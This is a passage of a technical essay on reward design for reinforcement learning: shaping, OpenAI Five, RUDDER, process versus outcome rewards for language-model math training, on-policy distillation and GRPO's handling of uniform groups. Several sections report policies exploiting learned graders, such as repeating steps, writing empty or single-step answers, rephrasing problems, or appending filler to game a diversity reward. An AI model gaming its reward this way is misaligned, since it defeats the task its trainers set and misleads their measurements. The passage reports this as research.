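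The ideal guess would be the true value of each state, which is the total reward the best policy earns from there. A designer who knew these values would already have solved the task, but a rough version may be easy to write down. In one of Ng and colleagues' grid tests, a move went in the intended direction 80 percent of the time and in a random direction otherwise, and each step cost one point. They estimated the value of a square as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8, so a square ten moves away would get −12.5.

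Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, worked out when a rough guess of each state's value reduces the experience an agent needs. Even the best general method of exploration may have to visit every state. With a guess, the agent can skip some states, provided it knows how wrong the guess might be. Gupta and colleagues assume that a state's true value is never more than β times the guess. If the guess for a corridor on the left is 0.2 and β is 2, that corridor is worth at most 0.4. Once the agent has learned that going right is worth 0.5, it can ignore the left corridor and any states it can reach only through that corridor.

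Their algorithm caps the agent's estimates at β times the guess, which rules out parts of the maze, as in the corridor example. It also makes the bonus for exploring a state proportional to the guess, so the agent spends less time on states that look unpromising.

The resulting theorem limits the agent's *regret*, the total reward it loses over T attempts compared with the best policy. The main term grows with √(S × T), where S counts only the states that the guess can't rule out. The average loss per attempt therefore shrinks with √(S/T), which means that ruling out half the states should roughly halve the attempts needed to reach a given level. (This is a limit on how badly the algorithm can do, and it leaves out smaller terms, so actual savings may differ.)

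Gupta and colleagues tested the algorithm in three small mazes with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. The guess helped a great deal in the double corridor, where the agent started in the middle, with the goal to the left and many useless states to the right. It helped much less in the single corridor, where every path led the same way, so there was little to rule out. Capping the estimates usually helped more than scaling the bonuses.

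The guesses didn't have to be very accurate. Gupta and colleagues made them by randomly distorting the true values, and distortions of up to a factor of 1.5 did little harm. Much larger distortions slowed learning, especially in the corridors. Only a few paths there led to the goal, so a bad guess along one of them did more harm than in an open grid, where the agent could go around it.

This explains a lot about why shaping can help, but the test favoured shaping. The guesses came from the true values, which a designer wouldn't have, and the mazes were small enough for the agent to count its visits to every state. The algorithm also uses the guess as a cap and a weight on exploration, whereas designers usually add a reward for progress and leave the learning algorithm unchanged. Such rewards don't always help; the robot arm in the hindsight experiments failed with a reward based on distance.

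There is less evidence from larger tasks. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that most studies of whether potentials speed up learning used grid-worlds and other simple systems, while robotics research mostly used ordinary shaping. Gupta and colleagues also note that designers rarely use potentials in practice and usually write rewards that might be biased.

### OpenAI Five

OpenAI used a hand-written reward for progress to train OpenAI Five, the program that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes fight to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and the program makes roughly 20,000 decisions per hero in that time, so a reward given only for winning would be extremely sparse over steps.

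*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) lists more than twenty rewards. Winning gave each hero 5 points, and destroying one of the enemy's barracks gave each hero 6. A hero lost a point for dying and gained 0.006 points for each unit of gold. A hero lost 0.6 points for killing an enemy hero, because a kill also brings gold and experience, and the designers thought that the rewards for these alone were too large.

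They chose the rewards at the start of the project from their own knowledge of the game and made only minor changes later. They also made three adjustments:

1. They subtracted the enemy heroes' average reward from each hero's reward, so that one team's gain was always the other's loss.
2. They multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play. Heroes grow much stronger during a game and would otherwise earn most of their reward late, drawing the learning away from the opening. At 30 minutes, destroying a barracks was worth about 1.3 points, well below the 5 for a win.
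3. They let heroes share rewards with their teammates, to a degree that they could change during training.

Berner and colleagues say that they modelled the rewards loosely on potentials and that the guarantee doesn't apply. One reason is that a hero earned points for gaining gold but didn't lose them when it spent or lost the gold, just as the bicycle agent kept its reward when it rode away from the goal. Health worked more like a potential, because a hero lost points when it lost health. The first adjustment probably helped to prevent loops, since neither team gained any reward from gold when both collected the same amount.

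Although the shaped reward came with no guarantee, it produced an agent that was very good at winning. OpenAI Five beat the champions 2–0 and won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games against the public, including games its opponents abandoned.

Sharing rewards across the team added noise to each hero's reward. If a teammate destroys a tower and every hero gets a share of the reward, a hero that was standing idle is rewarded for something unrelated to anything it did. The designers wanted the heroes to work for the team eventually, but Berner and colleagues found that less sharing early in training lowered the gradient variance. This gave each hero a clearer signal while it was still learning to move and fight.

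Berner and colleagues also trained a version on wins and losses alone, in a smaller experiment. It reached a rating of 155 on TrueSkill, a scale on which random play scores 0 and a ten-point lead means winning about 85 percent of games. A simple scripted program scored about 100, so the agent beat it consistently, which surprised them. But it needed far more experience than the same kind of agent trained with the shaped reward. Judging from its games, it also played the opening less well, though it had learned to coordinate fights towards the end.

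The version that beat the champions had a rating of 254, but it trained on a much larger scale, so the gap of 99 points doesn't measure the effect of shaping. Even the direct comparison changed the time horizon as well as the reward. The shaped agent discounted future rewards over about three minutes, which would reduce a win 45 minutes away to less than a millionth of its value. The win-or-loss agent therefore used a horizon of an hour, which left the win with nearly half its value. The longer horizon may account for some of the extra experience that agent needed. The two effects would be hard to separate, because an agent with no rewards along the way has to look that far ahead.

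### Sparse first, dense later

The designer can also change the reward during training. *Unveiling the Significance of Toddler-Inspired Reward Transition in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* and its successor start from an analogy with small children, who explore freely before they pursue particular goals. In both papers, the agent first trains on a sparse reward for reaching the goal and later also receives potential-based shaping rewards.

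Because the added reward comes from a potential, it doesn't change the best policy, so any benefit has to come from what the agent experiences while learning. Wiewiora's result suggests that, at least for an agent that keeps its estimates in a table, turning on the shaping partway through training has the same effect as adding the potential to the estimates learned so far. The potential then adjusts estimates based on experience the agent already has, instead of influencing which experience it gathers from the start. That might explain why an early sparse phase could help if the potential is misleading.

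In both papers, agents were trained to manipulate objects with a robot arm and to navigate from a first-person view. *Unveiling the Significance of Toddler-Inspired Reward Transition in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that the switch raised success rates, reduced the experience agents needed and improved generalization. Its successor, *From Sparse to Dense*, also reinterprets the psychologist Edward Tolman's maze experiments as support for letting a learner explore freely at first.

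The 2024 paper also examined the *loss surface*, a landscape in which each point is a setting of the network's weights and the height is the training error. A network can get stuck in a *local minimum*, a hollow where every small change to the weights increases the error even though a lower point exists elsewhere. After the switch from sparse to dense reward, these minima were shallower and the surface was smoother. Shallower minima should be easier to escape, which fits the better results. But a plot of the surface can show only a few of the very many directions in which the weights can change, and a smoother surface alongside better generalization doesn't prove that one caused the other.

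Arm manipulation and navigation are harder than a grid of squares, but they cover only a small part of what people train agents to do. They are also weak evidence about tasks where the agent almost never reaches the goal during the sparse phase. On the chain of twenty choices, an agent would usually finish a sparse phase of 100,000 attempts without a single success, so it would learn nothing useful until the shaping began.

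## Mathematics training that marks the answer or each step

A language model that trains on mathematics can usually solve some of the problems before reinforcement learning begins, so it depends less on luck than the robots and game-playing agents did. But a solution can be thousands of tokens long, and a single mark at the end doesn't show which of them made the answer right or wrong. Working that out is called *credit assignment*. An *outcome reward* marks only the final answer, while a *process reward* marks each step in the solution.

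### One mark for every token

With an outcome reward, the update from one attempt is

A × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)

Here T is the number of tokens, g₁ is the direction that makes the first token more likely, and so on. The advantage A is the same for every token.

Suppose the answer depends on only one token in a solution, a choice between adding and multiplying, and the model chooses correctly half the time. The advantage is +1 after the right choice and −1 after the wrong one. The update also raises or lowers the probability of every other token, even though those tokens didn't affect the answer. These changes cancel over many attempts, but they add noise to the update from any single attempt.

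*Coupled Off-Policy Correction*, or *COPC* (2026), a paper on training with attempts from slightly outdated policies, states that in general the variance of an attempt's update is the sum of the variances of the tokens' contributions, plus twice the sum of the covariances between pairs of tokens. In the example the covariances are all zero, so a solution of 1,000 tokens has about ten times the gradient variance of one with 100. The useful part of the update, on the deciding token, stays the same size, so the longer solution needs about ten times as many attempts for an equally clear update. If the contributions are positively correlated, the variance grows faster with length.

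Accurate step rewards would remove the noise by giving the deciding token its +1 or −1 and every other token 0. They also help when every step matters. If each of twenty steps independently adds or subtracts one point and the model is trained only on the total, the other nineteen steps add noise with a variance of 19 to each step's own point. Averaging that noise down to the size of the point takes about 19 attempts, whereas marking each step separately gives its point in one attempt.

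*The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) compares the growth in variance to a random walk. According to its analysis, high gradient variance leads to a sudden surge in the size of the updates, and training then collapses. It proposes a separate baseline for each token, based on how large the attempt's updates have been up to that point.

### Moving a late reward to the step that earned it

Other kinds of agents have the same trouble with late rewards. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) describe two ways for an agent to estimate how much reward an action will bring, both of which work less well when rewards are delayed. The agent can average the results of many complete attempts, but everything that happens after the action adds variance. Or it can correct each estimate using the estimate for the next step, but information about a late reward then moves back only one step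 at a time. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the number of corrections this second method needs grows exponentially with the delay.

RUDDER trains a network with a memory to predict an attempt's final return after every step. Each step's reward is the change in the prediction. If the network predicts 0.3, 0.8 and 0.7 after the first three moves and the attempt then earns 1, the moves get 0.3, 0.5 and −0.1, and a final correction of 0.3 brings the total to 1. The total for each attempt stays the same, so the best policy does too. Potential-based shaping adds up in the same way, but it keeps the late reward, which RUDDER replaces.

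In one test, an agent made 20 moves on a grid, but only the first two affected its score. Moving up and then right lost the agent 50 points immediately but earned it 150 at the end, while any other opening earned 50 immediately. Agents using RUDDER learned the best opening much faster than agents using potential-based shaping, even though Arjona-Medina and colleagues derived the shaping potentials from RUDDER's redistributed rewards.

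The gain on ordinary games was smaller. Across 52 Atari games, adding RUDDER to PPO sped up learning on 32 and slowed it on 20, and final scores were higher on 29 and lower on 23. It helped considerably on four games that Arjona-Medina and colleagues chose because the rewards come late, including *Bowling*, where it moved the reward to the actions that steer the ball. They warn that RUDDER's network takes time to train and that its errors can lead to rewards for steps that had no effect.

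*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several later methods, including one that spreads the return evenly over all the steps, much as GRPO gives every token the same advantage.

### How much a mark can teach

Information theory puts a ceiling on how much a pass/fail mark can convey. If a fraction p of attempts succeed, one mark carries on average

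H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. That is 1 bit when half the attempts succeed, but only about 0.08 bits when one in a hundred does. A hundred attempts at such a problem yield about 8 bits in total, however long the solutions are, and most of that comes from the single success. Since this is a ceiling, a model may learn less, especially if some of the marks are wrong.

Feedback on every token raises the ceiling. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) puts the information from an outcome reward at a fixed number of bits per attempt, whereas the information from a teacher model's feedback can grow with the number of tokens. In *on-policy distillation*, the model in training, called the student, writes an attempt, and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. The token's advantage is

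log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5, the advantage is −2.3 when the teacher gives it 0.05 and +0.18 when the teacher gives it 0.6. The student learns from its own attempts, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but with a dense reward over steps.

Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student model treated it as arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher model gave large penalties to the tokens that began the phrases that led to the error. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the text before it.

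On-policy distillation can take much less compute than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab quotes figures from the developers of the Qwen3 models, who started with a model that scored 55.0 percent on AIME'24, a set of competition math problems. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 percent in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 percent in 1,800 GPU hours.

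For a more direct comparison, Thinking Machines Lab trained a model with reinforcement learning, then used the trained model to teach the original one through distillation. The original model matched its teacher in under 10 updates, while reinforcement learning had needed 70. The lab estimates that distillation took 50 to 100 times less compute, partly because it used shorter attempts and smaller batches. Smaller batches were enough because the denser feedback made each update less noisy.

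These figures measure the compute needed to copy a skill that the teacher already had. Reinforcement learning had to discover the strategy, and Thinking Machines Lab says this search accounts for most of the compute. Denser feedback therefore doesn't cut compute by a factor of 50 when no available teacher has the skill.

*Self-distillation* aims to work without a stronger teacher. The same model acts as both teacher and student, but as teacher it sees extra context, such as a worked solution. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* presents this as an alternative to GRPO, which typically needs eight or more attempts per problem. In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues say it remains unclear which context to use and when feedback on every token helps or harms. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless treats Thinking Machines Lab's results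 as independent confirmation that distillation from a separate teacher is efficient.

### Marking the steps by hand

Feedback on steps can also come from a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a solution. The model can supply the reward for training the policy, or it can rank finished solutions so that the user sees the best one, without changing the policy.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, tested marking the final answer and marking each step on the grade-school problems in GSM8K. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, and the researchers trained a process reward model on these marks. An outcome reward model learned to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. The policy wrote 96 candidate solutions to a problem, or 96 candidates for each step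 under the process reward model, and learned to imitate one that did well.

| Reward used to train the policy | Wrong answers, one solution per problem | Wrong answers, with a reward model weighing 96 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation of human solutions only) | 41.1% | 14.1% |
| Correct final answer | 35.0% | 14.2% |
| Outcome reward model | 31.2% | 12.7% |
| Process reward model | 34.4% | 12.9% |

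Ranking helped far more than training. With training alone (middle column), the process reward model did about as well as checking the final answer and slightly worse than the outcome reward model.

Uesato and colleagues also measured how often a correct answer contained a faulty step. They used other versions of the policy, which started from five example solutions instead of thousands. After ranking, 12.4 percent of the correct answers contained a faulty step when the policy had trained on final answers, compared with 5.5 percent when it had trained on the outcome reward model's scores. These rates are rough because annotators often disagreed about what counted as a fault.

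The outcome reward model had apparently learned to check the working, although it was trained only on whether final answers were right. Its scores agreed with the step marks 85 percent of the time but with its training labels only 77 percent of the time. Uesato and colleagues expect outcome and process rewards to differ more outside mathematics, where bad steps can lead to highly rated results. Their experiments provide little evidence about gradient variance, because the policy learned by imitating selected solutions rather than from positive and negative advantages.

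In 2023, OpenAI researchers released 800,000 human labels for individual solution steps. A process reward model trained on these labels clearly beat an outcome reward model on the harder problems in MATH, and it helped a language model solve 78 percent of a representative sample. The researchers used the process reward model to pick the best of many finished solutions and did not train the policy on its scores, although Thinking Machines Lab cites the work as a reinforcement learning result.

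### Rewarding progress

Human marking is expensive, so later projects estimated the value of a step by having a model finish the solution many times from that point. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) reports that rewards of this kind had improved on outcome rewards by only 1 or 2 percent, and proposes rewarding a step for how much it changes the chance of reaching the right answer.

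That chance depends on which policy finishes the solution. If the policy being trained finishes it, the update is on average the same as with an outcome reward, because policy-gradient training already credits each step with the change it makes to that policy's chance of success. Measuring this change directly could make the update less noisy, but it would not change its average direction. Setlur and colleagues therefore use a different policy, which they call the *prover*, to finish the solution.

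A very strong prover does not help, because it can succeed after almost any step. Suppose the policy has a 10 percent chance of success after one step and a 30 percent chance after another. If the prover keeps the best of four attempts by the policy, its chances are 34 and 76 percent, and the gap between the steps grows from 20 to 42 percentage points. With 32 attempts, its chances are 97 and almost 100 percent, and the gap shrinks to 3 points.

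Setlur and colleagues prove a general version of this for an idealised update. The guaranteed improvement grows with the variance of the prover's progress scores across the steps the policy might take, and falls if the prover's ranking of those steps differs greatly from the policy's. This variance is useful signal as long as the two rankings roughly match.

Two Gemma models, one with 2 billion weights and one with 9 billion, were trained on MATH. With progress rewards added to the outcome reward, they reached the accuracy of outcome-only training five to six times faster and finished more than 7 points higher. The smaller model, before reinforcement learning, was the best prover for both. The speedup is measured in training iterations and excludes the partial solutions needed beforehand to train the model that predicts progress.

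The gain disappeared when the researchers rewarded a strong prover's chance of success instead of the change in that chance. The policy then learned only to rephrase the problem. A strong prover can still solve a rephrased problem, so every rephrasing earned a high score.

### Collecting step scores without solving the problem

Adding up step scores rewards extra steps, just as the boat race rewarded the agent for circling. If every plausible step scores 0.9, ten steps earn 9 points and a hundred earn 90, whether or not they help solve the problem. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that policies learned to repeat unnecessary steps. One of its remedies rewards the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps, which limits the total as potential-based shaping does.

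*Stop Summation* (2025) uses the lowest step score in a solution instead of the sum, so extra steps can't raise the total. The policy still exploited the reward in other ways. One version of the baseline penalised solutions with more steps, so the policy learned to write everything as one very long step. In other cases it wrote almost nothing and still got a high score, because the process reward model reads from left to right and couldn't detect that no solution would follow. Adding a check of the final answer helped, but a run that also doubled the step rewards collapsed after 365 training steps.

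Newer process reward models have similar weaknesses. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compares reward models trained with and without human step marks. One led the policy to give empty or nonsensical answers, and the other led it to write a single step and stop. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tells its grader to look for circular reasoning and deducts 0.3 points for it unless the final answer is exactly right.

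*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts why DeepSeek avoided process rewards for its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek had tried process reward models early in the project, but found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. It also concluded that a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and that retraining the reward model takes extra work.

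The company instead trained R1-Zero, a first version of the model, with fixed rules that checked its answers and their format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that this took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs. The same report describes reward hacking when a model scored helpfulness, with the trained model getting worse at solving complex reasoning problems. That is evidence against relying on learned graders in general, whether they mark steps or whole answers. "Inevitably" also seems too strong, since accuracy rose when Setlur and colleagues trained with learned step rewards.

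### How much harder outcome rewards have to be

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that learning from outcomes need not take vastly more data than learning from steps. They start with a collection of attempts and their total scores, and look for the step rewards whose sums best fit those totals. Any algorithm that expects step rewards can then use the result. They prove that, with high probability, the error in the estimated value of a policy is at most a constant times

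H^(3/2) × √(C log(|R|/δ) / n)

H is the number of steps, n the number of attempts, |R| the number of reward functions under consideration, and δ the allowed probability that the guarantee fails. C measures how rarely the data contain the situations and actions that the policy would encounter. For a fixed error, the upper limit on the number of attempts needed grows in proportion to H³, so solutions ten times as long need at most a thousand times as many attempts if everything else stays the same. This growth is much slower than in the chain of choices, where each extra choice doubled the number of attempts.

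The theorem assumes that the attempts come independently from one fixed policy, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning the policy changes as it learns. It also assumes that the data cover every situation and action that matters, that the total score is the sum of the step rewards, and that the true step rewards are among the candidates.

The coverage assumption is hard to satisfy for language models. Suppose an agent makes twenty random choices, each between a right and a wrong option, and its score is the number it gets right. Each right choice appears in half the attempts, so if a situation is defined only by the number of choices made so far, C is only 2. All twenty appear together about once in a million attempts, but the method doesn't require an attempt that gets all twenty right. For a language model, the situation is normally the entire text so far. Two solutions that differ in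 their first word never reach the same situation again, so covering the last step means covering the whole solution, and C can be enormous. Guarantees for learning from step rewards depend on the same kind of coverage, so the comparison still holds, but both guarantees may have little practical use.

With a pass/fail mark, the fitted step rewards could also be zero for every step except the last. Those rewards would fit the data perfectly but provide no new information about the earlier steps.

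The practical advantage of step rewards doesn't contradict the theorem, because a five- or sixfold saving is well within its limit and GRPO doesn't fit step rewards to totals as the theorem's method does. Jia and colleagues suggest that any practical gap probably comes from the algorithms. The growth of gradient variance with length fits this view, because that growth comes from policy-gradient methods, not the data.

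They also prove that using the change in any policy's chance of success as a process reward does not alter the best policy, whereas rewarding the chance itself can lead to a worse one. This is consistent with the rephrased questions that Setlur and colleagues found. As with potentials, preserving the best policy does not determine how fast the agent learns.

### Long agent tasks

Language-model agents that use tools may take many actions before they get a reward. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) notes that several studies found training less stable as these tasks grew longer, and attributes this to noise in the gradient. The problem arises partly because GRPO compares every action with the group's average result for the whole task. Suppose a quarter of a group's attempts to fix a program succeed, but an agent that has found the bug succeeds 90 percent of the time. In a successful attempt,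 the actions after finding the bug together raise the chance of success by only 10 percentage points, but GRPO credits each of them with 75 before dividing by the standard deviation. *From Outcomes to Actions* adds that rare actions can produce disproportionately large updates, which amplify the error.

Denser feedback has its own problems on these tasks. The blog post *On Policy Distillation* (2026), which discusses a paper on failures of the method, describes feedback on single tokens as surprisingly brittle over long tasks. Process rewards are also harder to define here than in mathematics, where a reader can check a step. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that it is often unclear until later whether an agent took the right action, so a process reward model has to estimate this from final results.

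*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) shows how such estimates can fail. Its process reward model learned from 10,000 attempts. When an agent then trained on its scores, the scores kept rising while the agent's success rate peaked and then began to fall. Training several reward models on different parts of the data did not expose the problem, because all their scores rose too.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* replaces the learned scores with automatic checks on each step, based on the type of result the step should produce. These checks need no human marks and are harder to exploit than a learned grader. But a step can produce the right type of result and still be useless, so the checks can't fully replace a reward for finishing the task.

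## Groups of attempts that all receive the same score

If every attempt in a group gets the same pass/fail score, GRPO learns nothing from any of them, however much compute it took to generate them. This is a more basic problem than not knowing how much credit each step deserves.

GRPO compares each attempt only with the rest of its group. If eight attempts all receive the same score, whether that is 0, 1 or a reward model's 0.73, each score equals the group's mean. The difference from the mean and the standard deviation are then both 0, so the formula for the advantage divides 0 by 0. According to *SCOPE-RL*, standard implementations set the advantage to 0 in this case. *BV-Blend* (2026) adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and proves that the advantage is still 0.

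The policy may still change when every attempt in a group receives the same score. Many training setups include a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting away from the original model, and *ExTra* (2026) points out that this penalty continues to act on such a group. The policy then moves a little, but the rewards don't affect the direction.

### How often groups are uniform

If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the chance that G attempts all get the same mark is

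p^G + (1 − p)^G

The first term is the chance that they are all right and the second the chance that they are all wrong.

| Success rate | Uniform groups of 8 | Uniform groups of 64 | Average attempts needed for one mixed group of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 53% | 104 |
| 5% | 66% | 4% | 24 |
| 10% | 43% | 0.1% | 14 |
| 30% | 6% | almost none | 8.5 |
| 50% | 0.8% | almost none | 8.1 |

Groups in which every attempt receives the same score are as common on easy problems that a policy solves 99 percent of the time as on hard problems that it solves 1 percent of the time.

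Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. They calculated that 44 percent of the problems would produce groups of eight attempts with identical scores, compared with 32 percent for groups of 16 and 17 percent for groups of 64. Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts gave 43 percent, close to the formula's estimate.

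On 11 percent of the problems, all 64 recorded attempts had the same result. Bay and Yearick treat these as problems that would give uniform results at any group size, which is probably too pessimistic. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries has a 53 percent chance of failing 64 times in a row, so some of these problems would produce both successes and failures in a large enough group.

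The share of uniform groups tends to grow as training succeeds. *DAPO* (2025), a report on a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, found that the number of problems for which every sampled answer was correct kept rising. Each update then uses fewer useful problems, which increases the gradient variance. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends logging the share of uniform groups from the first step, because learning can stop while the usual measurements still look normal.

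Uniform groups mostly waste attempts rather than bias the update. Bay and Yearick show that subtracting the group's mean is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to an unbiased method that compares each attempt with the average of the others. So if GRPO doesn't also divide by the standard deviation, the mixed groups compensate on average for the uniform ones. But the update varies more from one sample of attempts to the next, and most attempts at very hard or very easy problems contribute nothing to it.

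### Discarding, selecting and enlarging groups

DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization) replaces uniform groups, those in which every attempt is right or every attempt is wrong. It samples attempts at more problems than it needs, drops the uniform groups, and continues until the batch is full. If 44 percent of groups are uniform, each update takes about 1.8 times as many attempts.

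*DAPO* argues that the extra attempts from resampling need not slow training. If every machine has to wait for the longest answers before the next update, those few answers take up most of the time anyway. Training with resampling also reached the same performance sooner than training without it. But the extra attempts still use computing power, and the argument about time doesn't apply to systems that start the next stage before the long answers are finished.

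*DAPO* reports that its full system, using a model with 32 billion weights, scored 50 percent on AIME 2024, beating the previous best score, from a DeepSeek model of the same size. But the system combined four new techniques, so this score doesn't show how much resampling helped.

Bay and Yearick tested resampling on its own in a simulation of 6,000 artificial problems, each with one adjustable number that set its success rate. The starting rates came from Big-Math, and training ran for 150 steps with groups of eight attempts. Resampling raised the success rate on the hardest quarter of the problems faster than the other methods did, but it used 3.5 times as many attempts. They compared the methods by number of updates, so the result doesn't show that resampling produces more learning from a given number of attempts. Training on one problem in the simulation also couldn't improve performance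 on another, whereas a language model that learns to solve one equation usually gets better at others.

A trainer can avoid wasted attempts by choosing problems of middling difficulty in advance. When success rates are between 20 and 80 percent, at least 83 percent of groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures. But success rates change as the policy learns, and measuring them takes attempts. GRESO, a method that *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes in a survey of remedies, predicts from earlier rewards which problems would be uninformative and skips them. *LEEPS* (2026) also selects problems without generating extra attempts, but includes some whose usefulness is uncertain, which should help it detect when a problem that was too hard has become solvable. Choosing only middling problems would exclude the hardest ones, even though the policy has the most to gain from them.

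Larger groups are more likely to contain a right answer, but they don't reduce the number of attempts needed to find one. If 1 percent of attempts are right regardless of group size, it takes about 104 attempts on average to get a mixed group of eight, meaning one with both right and wrong answers, and about 135 to get a mixed group of 64.

A large group gives a better estimate of the update on hard problems. Bay and Yearick compared the average GRPO update from a group of a given size with the update from an unlimited number of attempts. On a problem with a 50 percent success rate, a group of eight gives 93 percent of the full update. When the success rate is 5 percent, the same group gives only 54 percent of the full update, and a group needs 69 attempts to reach 95 percent. Using one group size for every problem therefore uses too many attempts on problems of medium difficulty and too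 few on hard ones. For a fixed number of attempts, larger groups also mean fewer problems per update.

### Getting a signal from a uniform group

Other methods train on the uniform groups. The simplest approach is to replace the group's mean with a baseline from another source, such as past rewards in *BV-Blend*. If the policy has solved a problem 30 percent of the time and now fails all eight attempts, each attempt would get an advantage of −0.3 instead of 0.

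Subtracting the policy's usual success rate as a baseline is probably least useful on the hardest problems. If the policy usually solves a problem 1 percent of the time, a failed attempt has an advantage of −0.01 and a correct one has an advantage of +0.99. Failures are expected on such a problem, so the policy can't learn much from them even with a perfect baseline. If the policy has never solved the problem, the baseline is 0, and a failed attempt has an advantage of 0.

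*EmoGavel* (2026), a paper on models that judge preferences about emotional content, adds the known correct answer to any group in which every attempt was wrong. The added answer gets a positive advantage, so training moves the policy towards it. This makes sense if the answer is a short label, but for a mathematics problem, a correct final number without the working would teach the policy little about how to reach it. The method is also closer to imitation than to trial and error, because the policy didn't produce the answer it is learning from.

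*Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) adds a reward for answers that differ from the rest of the group. When all the attempts are equally accurate, only this second reward distinguishes them. If they are all wrong, the policy is rewarded for wrong answers that differ from the others.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, avoid this by multiplying the two rewards instead of adding them. The products are all 0 if every answer to a mathematics problem is wrong, so the model still learns nothing from that group. If every answer is right, those that take an unusual approach receive a higher reward. A separate classifier judges whether two solutions use the same approach.

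On four collections of competition problems, a model with 4 billion weights got 26.9 percent of its answers right after this training, compared with 23.4 percent after ordinary GRPO. Its chance of getting at least one right answer in 128 attempts was 61.0 percent, compared with 53.4 percent. A model with 14 billion weights also did better on both measures. Li and colleagues were trying to keep answers diverse, not to make use of groups with identical scores, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from groups that GRPO would have ignored.

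Another measure of diversity, which took less compute, was the share of four-token sequences in an answer that appeared in no other answer. With this measure, accuracy fell to 22.5 percent, slightly below GRPO. The policy had learned to follow its answers with remarks about how hard the problem was and what it had learned, since these were easy to make unique. When all the answers in a group otherwise receive the same score, only the extra reward separates them, so nothing counteracts its flaws.

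### The dispute over dividing by the standard deviation

How to treat nearly uniform groups is more controversial. Liu and colleagues, who proposed Dr. GRPO in 2025, left out the division by the standard deviation because they thought it gave these groups too much weight.

Bay and Yearick calculate the exact size of this effect. For pass/fail marks, the update from a group is the average direction that makes the right attempts more likely, minus the average direction that makes the wrong ones more likely, multiplied by a number. If k of G attempts are right, dividing by the standard deviation makes this number √(k(G − k))/G, which equals the standard deviation. Without the division, the number is the standard deviation squared.

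| Right answers out of 8 | With the division (GRPO) | Without it (Dr. GRPO) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The multiplier is largest for evenly split groups in both columns. The division only makes it fall less steeply as the split becomes more uneven. With the division, a group with one right answer has 66 percent of the multiplier of an even split, compared with 44 percent without it.

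Whether this is too much weight depends on the goal. Without the division, training aims to raise the average success rate, so an improvement from 5 to 6 percent counts as much as one from 50 to 51. With the division and very large groups, the first improvement counts 2.3 times as much as the second. An improvement from 94 to 95 percent gets nearly the same extra weight, which is harder to justify. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) takes the opposite approach to Dr. GRPO and amplifies the advantage of rare correct answers, but only on hard problems.

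The effect is modest at common group sizes. In Bay and Yearick's simulation with groups of eight, problems with a success rate below 10 percent or above 90 percent received 17.0 percent of the total update with the division and 14.3 percent without it. These problems so often produced groups with identical scores that the extra weight rarely applied.

Dividing by the standard deviation also raised the final success rate on the hardest quarter of the simulated problems from 0.88 to 0.99. Part of this gain may come from larger steps, since the standard deviation of pass/fail scores is never more than 0.5 and dividing by it at least doubles every update. Without the division, the agent will learn more slowly on all problems unless the learning rate is raised to compensate.

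Step size might also explain a large difference that Wang and colleagues reported in *RAGEN-2*. On FrozenLake, the game of crossing slippery ice, agents succeeded 70.9 percent of the time when trained with GRPO and 23.2 percent when trained with Dr. GRPO. On three other tasks, the two methods were within one percentage point of each other. Dr. GRPO also changes how the length of an answer affects the update, so the division may not explain the whole difference.

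#### Noisy scores

The case against dividing by the standard deviation is stronger when scores are noisy. Suppose a reward model gives eight equally good essays scores that differ by about 0.01, only because of its errors. The division turns these differences into advantages of around +1 and −1, as large as those in a group where the essays really differ in quality. The recommender model described earlier had a similar problem, and collapsed when GRPO magnified a single person's vote.

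Li and colleagues tested the division in both situations. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user requests, using a reward model to grade the responses, and then trained a mathematics model using an exact verifier.

| Test | With the division | Without it |
|---|---|---|
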